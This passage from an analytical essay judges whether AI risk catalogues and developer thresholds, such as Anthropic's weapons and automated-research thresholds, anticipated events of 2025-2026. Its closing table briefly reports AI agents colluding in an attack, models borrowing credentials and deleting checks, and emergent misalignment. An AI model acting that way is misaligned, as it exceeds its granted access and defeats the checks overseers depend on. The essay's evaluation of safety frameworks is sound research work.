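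The threshold for novel weapons also had a drafting problem. Anthropic admitted in the system card that, on a very literal reading, Mythos and many other models already gave weapons teams "significant help", because they made scientists generally more productive. It said it had meant much greater help, comparable to constant access to a world-leading expert. Anthropic revised the threshold in May 2026.

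If a company can reinterpret a threshold after a model meets its wording, the threshold may never constrain the company. In this case the explanation is believable, because an older version of the policy had described raising a team of new biology PhDs to roughly the level of a world-class state weapons programme. But the episode is a good argument for specifying in advance a result that would count as crossing the threshold.

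Anthropic's entry for automated AI research comes closer to that. One way to reach its threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly because of automation. In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, so progress is 3 × 3 = 9-fold. At double speed, it would be 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

Applying this numerical threshold also required judgement. Before Mythos, Anthropic measured progress at 1.86 to 4.3 times the earlier pace, and most of that range is above 2. The company still concluded that Mythos had not crossed the threshold, because it traced the gains to human research through interviews with its staff. Staff thought Mythos made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that this help would less than double the overall pace. Anthropic admitted that it was less confident in its conclusion than for any earlier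 model. It also said it could not publish the details of the research behind it, so outsiders can check the arithmetic but have to trust the company about what caused the gains.

### How far to trust the scores

The table at the end of this section lists six events and two hazards that have not fully arrived. On a generous standard, which requires only that some earlier catalogue entry fit the event, five of the six events pass, and emergent misalignment is the exception. A stricter standard requires that the developer already had a threshold in force that changed what it did with the model, and only one of the six, Astra, clearly meets it. With so few events, adding or removing one would noticeably change either rate.

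Hindsight pushes scores towards the generous reading. The template that mentions collusion between AI systems lists 11 capabilities, 8 propensities and 8 features of a model's situation for developers to consider. Taking one from each list gives 704 combinations (11 × 8 × 8). One of them (offensive cyber skill, collusion and a lack of oversight) describes the Hugging Face incident quite well, but a reader in 2025 had no reason to pick it out from the other 703. A scorer who starts from the incident picks the matching combination without noticing that the template didn't single it out.

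One remedy is to show judges a mix of real and invented incidents, without telling them which are real, and ask which incidents each catalogue entry fits. If an entry fits the invented incidents as well as the real ones, it deserves little credit for predicting the real ones.

The choice of cases also biases the table. All six events became public, and most became famous because they surprised people, so they probably make the catalogues look worse than a list of every new ability would. But the table can't include abilities that nobody has noticed, which makes the catalogues look better. To reduce the first bias, somebody could take all nine capabilities listed in 2023 and record whether, when and how strongly each had appeared.

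Vague entries can't fail, as an example from computer security shows. MITRE ATT&CK is a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. When Anthropic compared it with 13,873 observations of malicious activity, every one fitted an existing category. Yet the catalogue had no entry for AI choosing and carrying out the steps of an attack without a person, which distinguished the most dangerous attackers. A defender who looked only at the 100% coverage would have concluded that nothing important had changed.

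Entries with dates are easier to judge. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues predicted that models with Mythos's level of ability would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. Anyone will be able to check this by the end of May 2027, provided people agree on whether a model that refuses most hacking requests counts as available.

| Event or hazard | Closest earlier entry | Coverage | Resolution | Lead time | Kind of miss |
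| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview exploits unknown flaws (April 2026) | Anthropic's watch list, May 2025; "cyber-offence", May 2023 | Yes, but no longer in Anthropic's main policy | Medium: names the skill, with no threshold or date | 11 months; 35 from the broad entry | Mistimed, by about 7 months against the trend |
| GPT-6 Astra rated Critical (September 2026) | OpenAI's Critical level, April 2025 | Yes | High, but no date | Over 16 months | None in the entry, though safeguards were late |
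| AI out-persuades experts (June 2026) | "Persuasion and manipulation", May 2023 | Yes elsewhere; OpenAI had dropped it | Low | 37 months from the broad entry | Unlisted at OpenAI, by choice |
| About 700 agents join an attack (July 2026) | "Colluding" in METR's template, August 2025 | Partly | Low | 11 months | Break-in skill undetected; cooperation on this scale unlisted |
| Emergent misalignment (2025) | None beyond misalignment in general | No | None | None | Unlisted, and acquired after release |
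| Models borrow credentials and delete checks (December 2026) | OpenAI's existing tests for exceeding permissions | Yes | Low | Unclear | None; audits added the detail |
| Novel biological weapons | Anthropic's threshold for state programmes, May 2025 | Yes | Medium; Anthropic later revised the wording | Still running | None so far |
| AI doubles the pace of AI progress | Anthropic's threshold for automated research, 2026 | Yes | High, but the cause is hard to verify | Still running | None declared |
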